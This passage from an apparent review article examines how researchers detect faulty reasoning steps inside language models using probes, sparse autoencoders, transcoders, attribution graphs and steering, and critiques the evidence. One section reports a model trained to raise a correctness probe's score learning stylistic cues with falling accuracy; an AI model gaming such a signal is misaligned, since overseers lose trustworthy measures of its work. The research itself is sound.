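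However, the measure of order is sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes produces partly random text from early layers, which can include common names, such as countries, by coincidence. A single coincidence can move an entity's first appearance to an earlier layer. When they kept only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the questions, the average gap between the answer and the first intermediate entity almost disappeared for four-step questions in Llama, with the answer appearing at layer 5.8 and the entity at layer 5.9. In the unfiltered data for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the answer to four-step questions appeared about four layers after the first intermediate entity. Counting how often the same names appear in descriptions of unrelated questions would show how much of the inversion is due to chance.

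A model may answer correctly without using the intermediate entity. It may have learned to associate a song directly with the singer's mother, for example from an article that mentions both. Pan and colleagues cite work in which removing questions that allow such shortcuts reduced performance by a factor of nearly three. A missing intermediate result can therefore mean that the model took a shortcut to the right answer.

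### Competing answers

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied competition between right and wrong answers in written reasoning. It tested four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks that can be given more steps without requiring new skills, for example by making the numbers in a multiplication longer. As the number of steps grew, most of the additional errors in each task were of only one or two types. In Parity-NL, where the model tracks a state through a series of actions by named people, recalling the wrong name accounted for 78.6% of errors at 50 steps.

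The team looked for the cause in the *attention heads*, components of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. They measured how much a head contributes to a predicted token by subtracting its output a from the hidden state h and comparing the token's probability p under the logit lens:

contribution = [p(h) − p(h − a)] / p(h)

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, a few heads in the later layers had contributions of about 0.8 on Parity-NL. Six of the top ten heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. Li and colleagues then applied the logit lens to two of these answer-writing heads when the model was wrong. The wrong token ranked 2.47 on average and the correct token 4.33 in a vocabulary of well over 100,000 tokens, so the correct name was among the leading candidates when the model wrote the wrong one.

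But these heads may just copy names from the problem, in which case other names from the same problem might rank nearly as high as the correct one. Comparing these ranks would show whether the heads carry information specific to the right answer.

To find the source of the competition, Li and colleagues switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero at every token. Both right and wrong predictions depended on a small set of basic heads. The other heads that supported right predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported wrong ones. Switching off any one of four heads that supported wrong predictions raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6 where the model had been wrong. The effect also appeared on new examples. This suggests that the model could have produced the right token from the same text and that these heads interfered.

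Li and colleagues describe this as competition between correct and erroneous reasoning. That may be too strong, since three of the four heads are in the model's first layer, which has access only to the tokens and their positions. The heads might instead disrupt how the model processes the text, leaving later layers to reason correctly from poor input.

### Knowing which value to look for

To look for Stevie Wonder in a hidden state, a researcher must already know that he is the singer. The studies of two-step questions took the correct intermediate entities from databases, and an operator who had such a database could usually check the answer without examining hidden states. The logit lens and Patchscopes can produce words without being given a target, but a researcher still has to decide which of those words should be there.

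The method of Sun and colleagues avoids part of this problem. After training, the two digit probes need no reference answer for a new sum. However, they can be applied only where the next token is known to be the hundreds digit of a sum, which is easy to tell only when the model writes equations in a fixed format. When Gemma explained its additions in its own words, the team used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find the numbers and the result in each step. The best detector's accuracy fell to 72% in this setting. The probes could still decode the written digit in up to 87% of steps, but the correct digit in only 69%.

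Many reasoning steps have no single value, such as a hundreds digit or a named entity, for a probe to decode. Examples include choosing a method, dividing a problem into cases and claiming that a theorem applies. A general detector such as the step probe of Ni and colleagues can score these steps because it is trained on right-or-wrong labels, but its score does not identify which part of a step is wrong.

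## Sparse features and attribution graphs of faulty steps

Sparse autoencoders break a hidden state down into thousands of candidate features, which they learn without labels. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to, so they don't need to know in advance which value to look for. With a related tool, the transcoder, they can also trace how active features influence one another and the next token.

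### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely has one clear meaning, because models seem to represent many more concepts than a hidden state has numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

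ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of f at zero, either by penalising the sum of the entries of f or by keeping only the k largest. Each entry of f is called a *feature*, and its column in W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the hidden state.

Suppose the hidden state is (1.2, 1.6) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the state with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, but the third can do it alone with a strength of 2, so a sparse code uses the third. If that feature is active mainly on tokens in multiplications, researchers would call it a multiplication feature.

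A *transcoder* has the same structure but a different target. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. A transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP.

This substitution makes influence easy to calculate. An active feature i adds f_i · d_i to the hidden state, where d_i is its direction. A feature j in a later layer responds according to how well the hidden state matches its encoder weights e_j. Ignoring the rescaling between layers, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

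contribution = f_i × (d_i · e_j)

If f_i is 2, d_i is (1, 0.5) and e_j is (0.4, 0.6), feature i contributes 2 × (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.4 to feature j. If feature j's total input is 2, feature i supplies 70% of it. Influence between tokens also passes through attention, and the method fixes the attention weights at their values in that run.

An *attribution graph* collects these contributions for the model's prediction at one token. Its nodes are the tokens so far, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its edges are the contributions. Extra "error" nodes represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce.

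### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the graphs of invalid steps differ from those of valid ones. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages, which they applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. *Replace the MLPs.* They trained a transcoder for each MLP on 10 billion tokens of web text. Each has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 largest at every token.
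2. *Build the graph.* At the last token of each step, they traced influence backwards from up to ten likely next tokens, through at most 4,096 features.
3. *Extract statistics.* They kept the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence and summarised the graph in a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of active features, their strength and distribution over the layers, the density of the graph, the length of its paths, and the probability and entropy of the next token.
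4. *Train a classifier.* Gradient-boosted trees predicted the step label from these numbers.

A graph built at the last token of a step explains the model's prediction of what comes after it. If the model has just written "7 × 14 = 98" where it should have added, the graph shows how the model predicts what follows 98. Zhao and colleagues compare the graph to the execution trace of a computer program, but the computation that led to the mistake appears in the graph only to the extent that it still influences the next token.

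The data came from three tasks: evaluating Boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)", evaluating arithmetic expressions with up to ten operators, and solving GSM8K word problems. In each trace, the team discarded everything after the first invalid step.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Invalid steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
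| AUROC, best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| AUROC, logistic regression on hidden states | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| AUROC, MLP on hidden states | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| False-positive rate, CRV | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |
| False-positive rate, best baseline | 88.4% | 63.3% | 86.3% |

The false-positive rate is the share of valid steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the invalid ones. The probability of the most likely next token was the baseline with the best AUROC on Boolean expressions. On the other two tasks, the best baseline was "energy", which combines the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens.

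CRV had the best AUROC and the lowest false-positive rate on all three tasks, but errors are so rare that most of its alarms would be false. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 invalid ones and flag about 3,700 valid ones. Among 10,000 Boolean steps, it would catch 19 of the 20 invalid ones and flag about 7,900 valid ones. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research instrument because building a graph for every step takes far too much computation for routine monitoring.

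The Boolean score is also uncertain. The test set was a fifth of the data and contained only about 50 invalid steps, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. Replacing the boosted trees with a random forest, another method that combines decision trees, lowered the score to 0.617.

### Which steps counted as invalid

For the synthetic tasks, the team kept a step only if two methods gave it the same label. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B judged the step. In the second, the original model wrote out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value had changed. Because a Boolean expression has only two possible values, a wrong simplification often has the right value by chance. The program would then label the step valid, and the team dropped the step if Llama judged it invalid.

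This filter seems to have removed most Boolean errors. The model's final-answer accuracy implies roughly 3,900 wrong answers, but the data contain only about 250 invalid steps. The AUROC is therefore based on a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the model's mistakes.

On GSM8K, where the labels came from the judge alone, there may be the opposite problem. The model answered about 319 of the 1,319 test problems wrongly, yet the judge marked about 577 steps as invalid. The team kept at most one invalid step per trace, so the judge must have found an invalid step in at least a quarter of the traces with a right answer. ProcessBench's human annotators found one in only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a right answer. Those solutions came from other models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many of the judge's "errors" were valid steps. On about 700 synthetic steps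 that people also checked, the judge agreed with them on 84.1%, and they agreed with one another on 87.3%.

### Probes that scored close to chance

CRV's advantage over hidden-state probes is surprising, because the transcoder features come from the same hidden states. One reason may be that the probes were poor. They received a step's average hidden state from one layer, chosen on a small validation set. On the Boolean and GSM8K tasks, this was layer 0 for both probes. Layer 0 holds the embeddings of single tokens before the model has combined them, so an average over a step resembles a word count, and the probes on those two tasks were in effect simple text baselines.

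Ni and colleagues' step probes suggest that hidden states can do much better. Their area under the precision-recall curve was 0.65 to 0.67 on GSM8K, where about 6% of steps were invalid. Zhao and colleagues, whose data had a similar share of invalid steps, report 0.143 for CRV and at most 0.086 for their own probes. The models, labels and training data all differ, so these figures aren't enough to rank the methods. But they make it doubtful that CRV has beaten a good hidden-state probe.

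The type of classifier does not explain the gap. A logistic regression on the graph statistics scored 0.738 on GSM8K, higher than the boosted trees did, while a logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.559. At least for this label, the graph statistics are therefore easier for a classifier to use than the average hidden state.

### Length, step type and what was predictable beforehand

Zhao and colleagues do not compare CRV with step length or with a model trained on the step's text, either in the main results or in the appendices. They also report no shuffled-label control, only a dummy classifier that guesses from the label proportions and scores about 0.5. The lack of a shuffled-label control matters less than the other two omissions, because the arithmetic test set has more than 350 invalid steps and luck could not plausibly produce an AUROC of 0.925 on that many.

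A text baseline matters more, because steps differ in ways unrelated to mistakes. Many traces open with a line such as "we need to follow the order of operations", which is almost never wrong. For GSM8K, the team instructed the judge to accept introductory phrases and accurate restatements of the problem. If 30% of the valid steps were like this, a detector that recognised only them would have an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.702 for CRV. A word count might detect such steps, though the weak scores of the layer-0 probes are some evidence against such a simple explanation.

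The graph statistics may partly reflect length. One statistic that separated valid from invalid GSM8K steps was the total number of active features. Since each transcoder keeps at most 128 features per token, this total should grow almost in proportion to the number of tokens so far. A classifier could use it to estimate how long the problem is and how far the trace has progressed. Training the same boosted trees on token counts and step position would show how much of CRV's score these explain.

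The experiments partly control for difficulty. On arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues scored expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, and CRV clearly outperformed the other methods each time. The number of operators therefore can't explain its advantage, although steps within one expression still differ in difficulty.

The appendix has a more informative comparison, in which the team also built graphs at the last token of the *previous* step, before the model had written any of the step to be judged.

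| AUROC | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph from before the step | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.703 |
| Graph from after the step | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

On GSM8K, CRV scored the same with a graph from before the step as with one from after it. On arithmetic, the earlier graph scored 0.36 above chance and the later one 0.425. CRV must therefore get much of its score by predicting which steps are likely to go wrong. This could reflect a plan that the model has already formed, but it could equally reflect the difficulty or type of the next step. The extra 0.065 on arithmetic is better evidence that CRV detects something about the mistake itself, though it may also come from the step's text, which was not available before the step.

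The later graph is better on only five of the nine combinations of task and metric, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as clearly and consistently better. Two of the four exceptions are on GSM8K.

### How much the graph contributes

The team removed one family of statistics at a time to see which ones mattered on arithmetic.

| Statistics used | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.925 | 37.1% |
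| Without counts and next-token uncertainty | 0.896 | 44.5% |
| Without feature activations and influence | 0.883 | 49.1% |
| Without the shape of the graph | 0.909 | 39.2% |

No single family accounts for the result. The classifier still scored 0.896 without next-token uncertainty, which requires no transcoder, so that family can't explain most of the result. The shape of the graph, including its density, hubs and paths, mattered least, which weakens the claim that errors have a characteristic structure in the flow of influence. Researchers can count active features and measure their strength without building a graph, so training a classifier on only those numbers would show whether graph construction, the most compute-intensive stage, is necessary.

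The team also projected all the statistics onto two dimensions. Invalid steps fell inside the region occupied by valid steps, but parts of that region contained only valid steps, and Zhao and colleagues call these parts a "zone of computational integrity". Introductory lines and restatements might also occupy a region of their own, however, so the plot doesn't show that a graph in this zone comes from a sound calculation.

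### Transfer between tasks

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 on GSM8K, below the energy baseline's 0.626, even though GSM8K solutions consist largely of arithmetic. Transfer was better between the two synthetic tasks, which share a format. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. The same results would arise if each classifier had learned which kinds of steps tend to be wrong in its own dataset. Two of the scores are below 0.5, which could happen if, for example, long steps are riskier in one dataset and safer in another.

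Testing within a single format would help separate these explanations. Researchers could write GSM8K-style problems that require the same calculations as the arithmetic expressions, or take one valid step and change only its result.

### Reasoning features and vocabulary

CRV uses totals and averages, so it doesn't depend on what any particular feature means, but explaining an error does. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, associated a feature with multiplication before using it to correct a single mistake. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text on which it is active, and that text may share words as well as a type of reasoning.

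In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond more strongly to reasoning than to other text. They counted a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it stayed inactive on ordinary text containing phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and stayed active when the reasoning was paraphrased.

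They took 64-token passages from two collections of written reasoning and from general web text. For each SAE feature, they recorded its highest activation in each passage, calculated Cohen's d between the activations on reasoning and web text, and kept the 100 features with the highest values as candidates. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text.

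In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active after this insertion. These figures include effects as small as d = 0.2, and Ma and colleagues used the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes it easier to cross a low threshold by chance. But effects of at least 0.8 were also common, occurring in 23% to 66% of the candidates in the 14 combinations that the main results cover.

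The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample over up to ten rounds. The first was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum, and the second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that left it below a twentieth. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to phrases that announce an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given".

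Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a word like "wait" always adds 1 to the same coordinate of the hidden state. The reasoning also contributes a total size of 1, but it varies so much that this is spread randomly over 100 other coordinates, at about 0.1 each. With a common form of sparsity penalty, the encoder subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coordinate and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the word keeps a strength of 0.7, but a reasoning coordinate stays nonzero only if it is more than three standard deviations from zero. On average, less than 0.3% of the reasoning component's squared size remains. This simplified model assumes that each feature matches one coordinate. A trained SAE could learn features that match common combinations of coordinates, so the calculation shows only that an SAE could favor vocabulary over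 reasoning.

The test is strict, because a language model given ten rounds might find counterexamples for almost any feature. It would help to know how often the same search rejects features whose meaning is undisputed. A feature that responds to "wait" may also take part in reasoning, since models often write that word just before correcting themselves. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many. Their results therefore do not refute CRV, but they show that a few words can change the number and strength of active features, which is another reason CRV needs a text baseline.

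### One sparse vector for a whole step

SAEs normally describe one token at a time, but a mistake may involve a whole step. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compress each step into a single sparse vector. An encoder reads the step and the text before it, and a decoder reconstructs the step from that earlier text and the vector. Since the decoder already has the context, the vector needs to hold only what the step adds. Both the encoder and decoder started as copies of a small language model, either Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B.

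Yang and colleagues then trained a three-layer MLP to predict whether a step was correct. They compared it with always guessing the more common label and with two uses of an ordinary token-level SAE.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (more common label) | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Token-level SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| Token-level SAE, all tokens combined | 74.4% | 86.9% |
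| Step vector, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Step vector, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Llama's dense vector before the sparse layer | 73.4% | 79.1% |

The step vectors beat always predicting the more common label by 8 to 16 points, but on MATH-500 the token-level SAE did slightly better than either step vector. The sparse Llama vector also beat the dense vector it is computed from. It can't contain more information than the dense vector, so its information must be easier to use.

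Yang and colleagues show that a small, separately trained encoder can detect some errors from the words of a step. The encoder receives only text, so it is a text-only baseline. They conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it, but their experiment can't show this because the encoder reads the finished step.

Another problem is that the labels apply to the decoder's rewrite of each step, not to the original. The GSM8K training solutions came from GPT-4 and were probably mostly right, so many of the errors may be the decoder's copying mistakes. In that case, the classifier could be detecting vectors that are hard to decode. It could also be using length, since another classifier predicted a step's length from the same vectors with a typical error of about two tokens. Predicting correctness from only the step's length and first word would test that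 explanation.

### Transcoder features of a failed trace

Subhnil and colleagues studied a different task and compared transcoder features with much stronger baselines. Their classifier received one finished but incorrect trace per problem and predicted whether the problem's failure type was "capability gap" or "lost partway", so the result does not show whether the features can separate valid steps from invalid ones.

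The team used publicly available transcoders for six layers of each Qwen3 model. For each feature, they summed its activation over all the tokens in the trace and recorded only whether the total was in the top tenth for the training problems. They compressed these yes-or-no values to 256 numbers and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines used the question with its difficulty rating, the number and length of the traces, the text of the wrong trace, and the probabilities of its tokens. The team fitted both a logistic regression and boosted trees to these inputs, separately and in combination, and compared the feature-based classifier with the best of the twelve results.

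| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,722 | 6,372 |
| AUROC, transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| AUROC, hidden states, same procedure | 0.580 | 0.646 |
| AUROC, best baseline without hidden states | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Lead over that baseline | 0.049 | 0.055 |

The lead is just above the team's margin of 0.05 at 8B and just below it at 4B. In each of six repetitions, the interval for the lead excluded zero but included 0.05, so the two models do not clearly differ. When the team removed problems whose labels might be faulty, the leads grew to 0.065 and 0.083, mainly because the baselines got worse.

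This is better evidence than CRV's comparison because the baselines had access to the question, the text and the length, but it does not show that the transcoders found meaningful features. The six transcoders have 983,040 features in total, 40 to 64 times the number of values in the hidden states, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect that this width explains part of the advantage over hidden states. The transcoders also reproduce only 34% to 56% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs.

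A transcoder's width could help even if its features had no meaning. Suppose a direction in the hidden state is +1 on half the tokens of a trace and −1 on the other half. Adding up the values gives zero, the same as for a direction that is never active. A transcoder sets negative values to zero, so the sum instead counts the tokens with +1. The team also set negative values to zero in the original coordinates of the hidden states, but a transcoder does this for many more directions. A random matrix of the same width would too, but nobody has tested one on these traces. If random features did as well as the transcoder's, the improvement would come from the wider encoding rather than from anything the transcoder had learned about the model's computation.

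Results on other tasks give some reason to doubt that SAE features help probes detect faulty steps. Subhnil and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which, on average over 113 classification datasets, probes on SAE features did no better than logistic regression on the original activations.

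## Acting on the error signal

A score only has to correlate with correctness to help an operator choose among outputs, so it can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information behind it. For example, long solutions to competition problems are wrong more often than short ones, so an operator with several solutions could reasonably discard the longest. But shortening a wrong solution would not correct it. Showing that the property behind a score contributes to the error is much harder, because researchers have to change the hidden states and see what the model does.

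### Stopping once an answer looks right

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to shorten reasoning. When the probe's score for an intermediate answer exceeds a threshold, the procedure cuts the trace there and returns that answer. In their test on MATH, the distilled 8B Llama model was 88.6% accurate without early stopping. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens without changing the accuracy, and a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% at an accuracy of 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

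A probe that detected only difficulty could produce much of this saving. It would stop the model at its first answer on easy problems, where that answer is usually right, and let it continue on hard ones. The fixed rule treats all problems alike, so beating it doesn't show that the probe detects whether an answer is right. A stronger comparison would be a rule that needs no hidden states and stops the model when it gives the same answer twice in a row.

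The saving also doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the model fails to use what it knows about correctness. The model may keep checking its answers simply because it learned to do so from the reasoning texts in its training.

### Choosing among several traces

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N traces for a problem and the probe picks the one with the lowest error score. Yuan and colleagues compared this with random choice and with majority vote, which returns the most common answer and needs no probe. The last column gives the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a correct trace whenever there is one.

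| Model | Traces | Random | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The probe never beat the majority vote, and with 12 traces from the 3B model it lost by 13 points. Its pooled AUROC of 0.95 was little help because selection compares traces of the same problem, and within a problem the probe's scores for right and wrong traces differed by only 0.55 standard deviations.

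Suppose 4 of 12 traces reach the right answer and the other eight end in eight different wrong numbers, so a majority vote returns the right answer. If a probe's scores for right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 0.55 standard deviations apart, the highest-scoring trace would be right about 57% of the time. That is better than the 33% of a random choice but much worse than the vote. A vote fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, so a probe could still be useful alongside it. Weighting each vote by the probe's score would test whether the probe improves the result.

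A probe that separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem should do better. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target, in a student course project at Stanford titled *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained by reinforcement learning with a program that checks the equations. Their probe read the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and had an average AUROC of 0.93 within problems. Choosing the best of 16 traces by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Their results table doesn't include a plain majority vote, so it is unclear whether this gain required the probe.

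### Asking for a second attempt

Researchers can also use a probe to decide when a model should try again. Sun and colleagues had the model redo the additions that their detectors flagged. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong. Since the detectors were at least 80% accurate on such steps, most of the remaining errors were probably ones the detectors flagged but the model failed to fix.

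Yuan and colleagues found the same difficulty with whole solutions. Asking for a revision every time lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.57 for the 3B model and from 0.70 to 0.67 for the 7B model. They also tried a perfect trigger, which requested a revision only when the answer was wrong. Accuracy rose by one percentage point for each model, so the 3B model repaired about one wrong answer in 40 and the 7B model about one in 30. A better probe could hardly have helped, because these models rarely corrected their mistakes even when asked at the right time.

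Yuan and colleagues argue that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", based on four interventions that include best-of-N selection and self-correction. But those two don't change any hidden state, so they can't test whether the signal contributes to errors.

### The probe as a training reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also used their probe in a second round of reinforcement learning, in which the model earned a reward for a high probe score instead of a correct equation. Accuracy fell by 25 points when they started from the model they had already trained with reinforcement learning, and by 22 points when they started from the version before that training. They attribute the drop to stylistic features that correlated with correctness in the probe's training data.

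Training a model to raise its probe score can break the correlation the probe learned. For example, if correct solutions usually state one answer and stop, the model can learn to write that way even when its answer is wrong. Using the probe only to select among solutions doesn't change how the model writes, so the correlation still holds.

Another version multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score, so a wrong equation received a low score however high the probe rated it. This prevented the collapse, but the 2.8-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. These training experiments cover one small model and one task, but they give a reason not to assume that a probe that works well for selection will also work as a training target.

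### Changing the hidden states

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a signal affects what a model writes. One is activation patching, described earlier. The other is *steering*, which adds a direction to the hidden states, or removes one, during generation.

Yuan and colleagues steered by subtracting part of each state along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, h · ŵ is the state's component in that direction, and α sets the strength. If h is (2, 1) and ŵ is (0.6, 0.8), the component is 2. With α = 1, the new state is (0.8, −0.6), whose component along ŵ is zero.

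Steering had small effects. The 3B model's accuracy was 53% without steering, 55% to 56% at strengths from 0.5 to 5, and 47% at a strength of 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% without steering to a high of 64% at a strength of 8.

The formula is a poor test at high strengths because it multiplies the component by 1 − α. With α = 8, a component of 2 becomes −14, which moves the state away from error. But a component of −2, which the probe associates with right answers, becomes +14. Even if this direction controlled correctness completely, strong steering could help some traces and harm others. Subtracting the same fixed vector from every state would avoid this problem.

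The patching experiment used problems that the model solved only some of the time. It either mixed hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem or replaced the attempt's states with them entirely. The subtraction was also retested on these problems.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 30% from a right trace | 0.52 | 0.20 |
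| 50% from a right trace | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 100% from a right trace | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Yuan and colleagues regard the fall to zero as their best evidence that the signal can't redirect reasoning.

### What a failed transplant can show

A half-and-half mixture did more damage than complete replacement. This may be because the average of two hidden states resembles nothing the model normally produces. The average is also shorter than the originals. If two vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their average is only 71% as long. A poor fit between states from a right trace and the new attempt is less likely to be the explanation on its own, because complete replacement should then have done the most damage.

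Besides any error signal, a hidden state also reflects the sentence in progress and helps determine the next word. Two solutions to the same problem are rarely at the same point in the same sentence, so a crude transplant can disrupt the model's writing whether or not the error signal matters. Mixing the states of two correct traces would be a useful control. If accuracy also fell to zero, the mixing itself would be the cause.

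Mehrafarin and Konstas provide indirect support for this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 46% of their questions correctly when asked for an immediate answer. When they copied in single states from its written reasoning, only 17% of the copied states on average led to a right answer, but some did so on questions that the model otherwise got wrong.

One result in the table suggests the opposite, but it probably comes from too few problems to be evidence for or against a causal role. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47, the largest gain in any of the steering and patching experiments. Every figure in that column is a multiple of 1/15, so the test probably had 15 problems, and the gain would be a change from five correct answers to seven.

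A probe's weights may also be the wrong direction to steer along. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is the error signal plus some noise, and another coordinate contains only the same noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). On average, the states of right and wrong traces differ only along (1, 0), so steering along the weights would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with errors. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from average states instead of probe weights.

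These experiments show that some simple ways of changing hidden states don't improve reasoning. They leave open whether the error signal helps cause the errors.

### Random directions of equal size

Any large enough change to the hidden states can alter a model's answers, so a successful intervention needs a control too. The usual control adds random vectors of the same length at the same layer.

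Sahoo and colleagues did this in their study of deduction, induction and abduction. They steered along the difference between the model's average states on two types of task and compared the result with steering along 20 random directions. The chosen direction gave 40.0% on their measure of accuracy, while the random directions averaged 31.7%. By the permutation formula given earlier, the reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so the 40.0% is weak evidence that the choice of direction mattered.

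The result does not rule out a causal effect, although Sahoo and colleagues suggest that it does. With 20 random directions, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if the chosen direction has a larger effect than all of them, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

In their Countdown project, Yeung and Ramaswamy tested a correctness direction in the same way, on 97 unfinished solutions. Accuracy without steering was 57.7%. Steering at three increasing strengths gave 56.7%, 59.8% and 51.5% with the probe's direction, and 63.9%, 57.7% and 54.6% with a random direction. The largest improvement, 6.2 points, came from a random direction. Yuan and colleagues compare their steered models only with unsteered ones, so their gains of up to four points could also be noise.

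Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the test after training the model to raise its probe score. Compared with a random direction, the probe's direction now did 8 points better, while another direction associated with correctness did 1.5 points worse. They conclude that training gave the probe's direction a causal role. That is plausible, but if the second test was as small as the first, the standard error of such a difference could be about 7 points.

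Deleting random directions may also be too weak a control, because hidden states hardly vary in some directions, and deleting one of those does little. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions along which the states varied about as much as along the probe's direction. This had almost no effect on the small networks in that study, so the damage from deleting the probe's direction did not come only from the amount of variation removed.

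### Refitting the probe after a deletion

Deleting a direction from a hidden state may not remove the information that a probe reads from it. Suppose a hidden state contains a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can use the second number, and so can the model. When deleting a direction has no effect, researchers often conclude that the model didn't need the information, but this assumes that the deletion removed it.

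Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe after each deletion, and found that deleting one direction usually left the information intact. In one small network that counted nested brackets, probe accuracy was 100% both before and after the deletion. In another network, which tracked whether a count was odd or even, accuracy was 98.7% before and 98.8% after.

A large effect is just as hard to interpret. On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. The deletion had damaged one form of the information that the model used, but the information was still available.

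Jiang then used *iterative nullspace projection*, a method from earlier work. It works as follows:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete that direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing, or until a set number of deletions.
4. Delete all these directions together while the model runs, and compare the loss with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

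On the odd-even task and a task about combining permutations, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above guessing. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random sets of the same size removed less than 4%. The networks therefore depended on these directions, and the small effect of single deletions was misleading.

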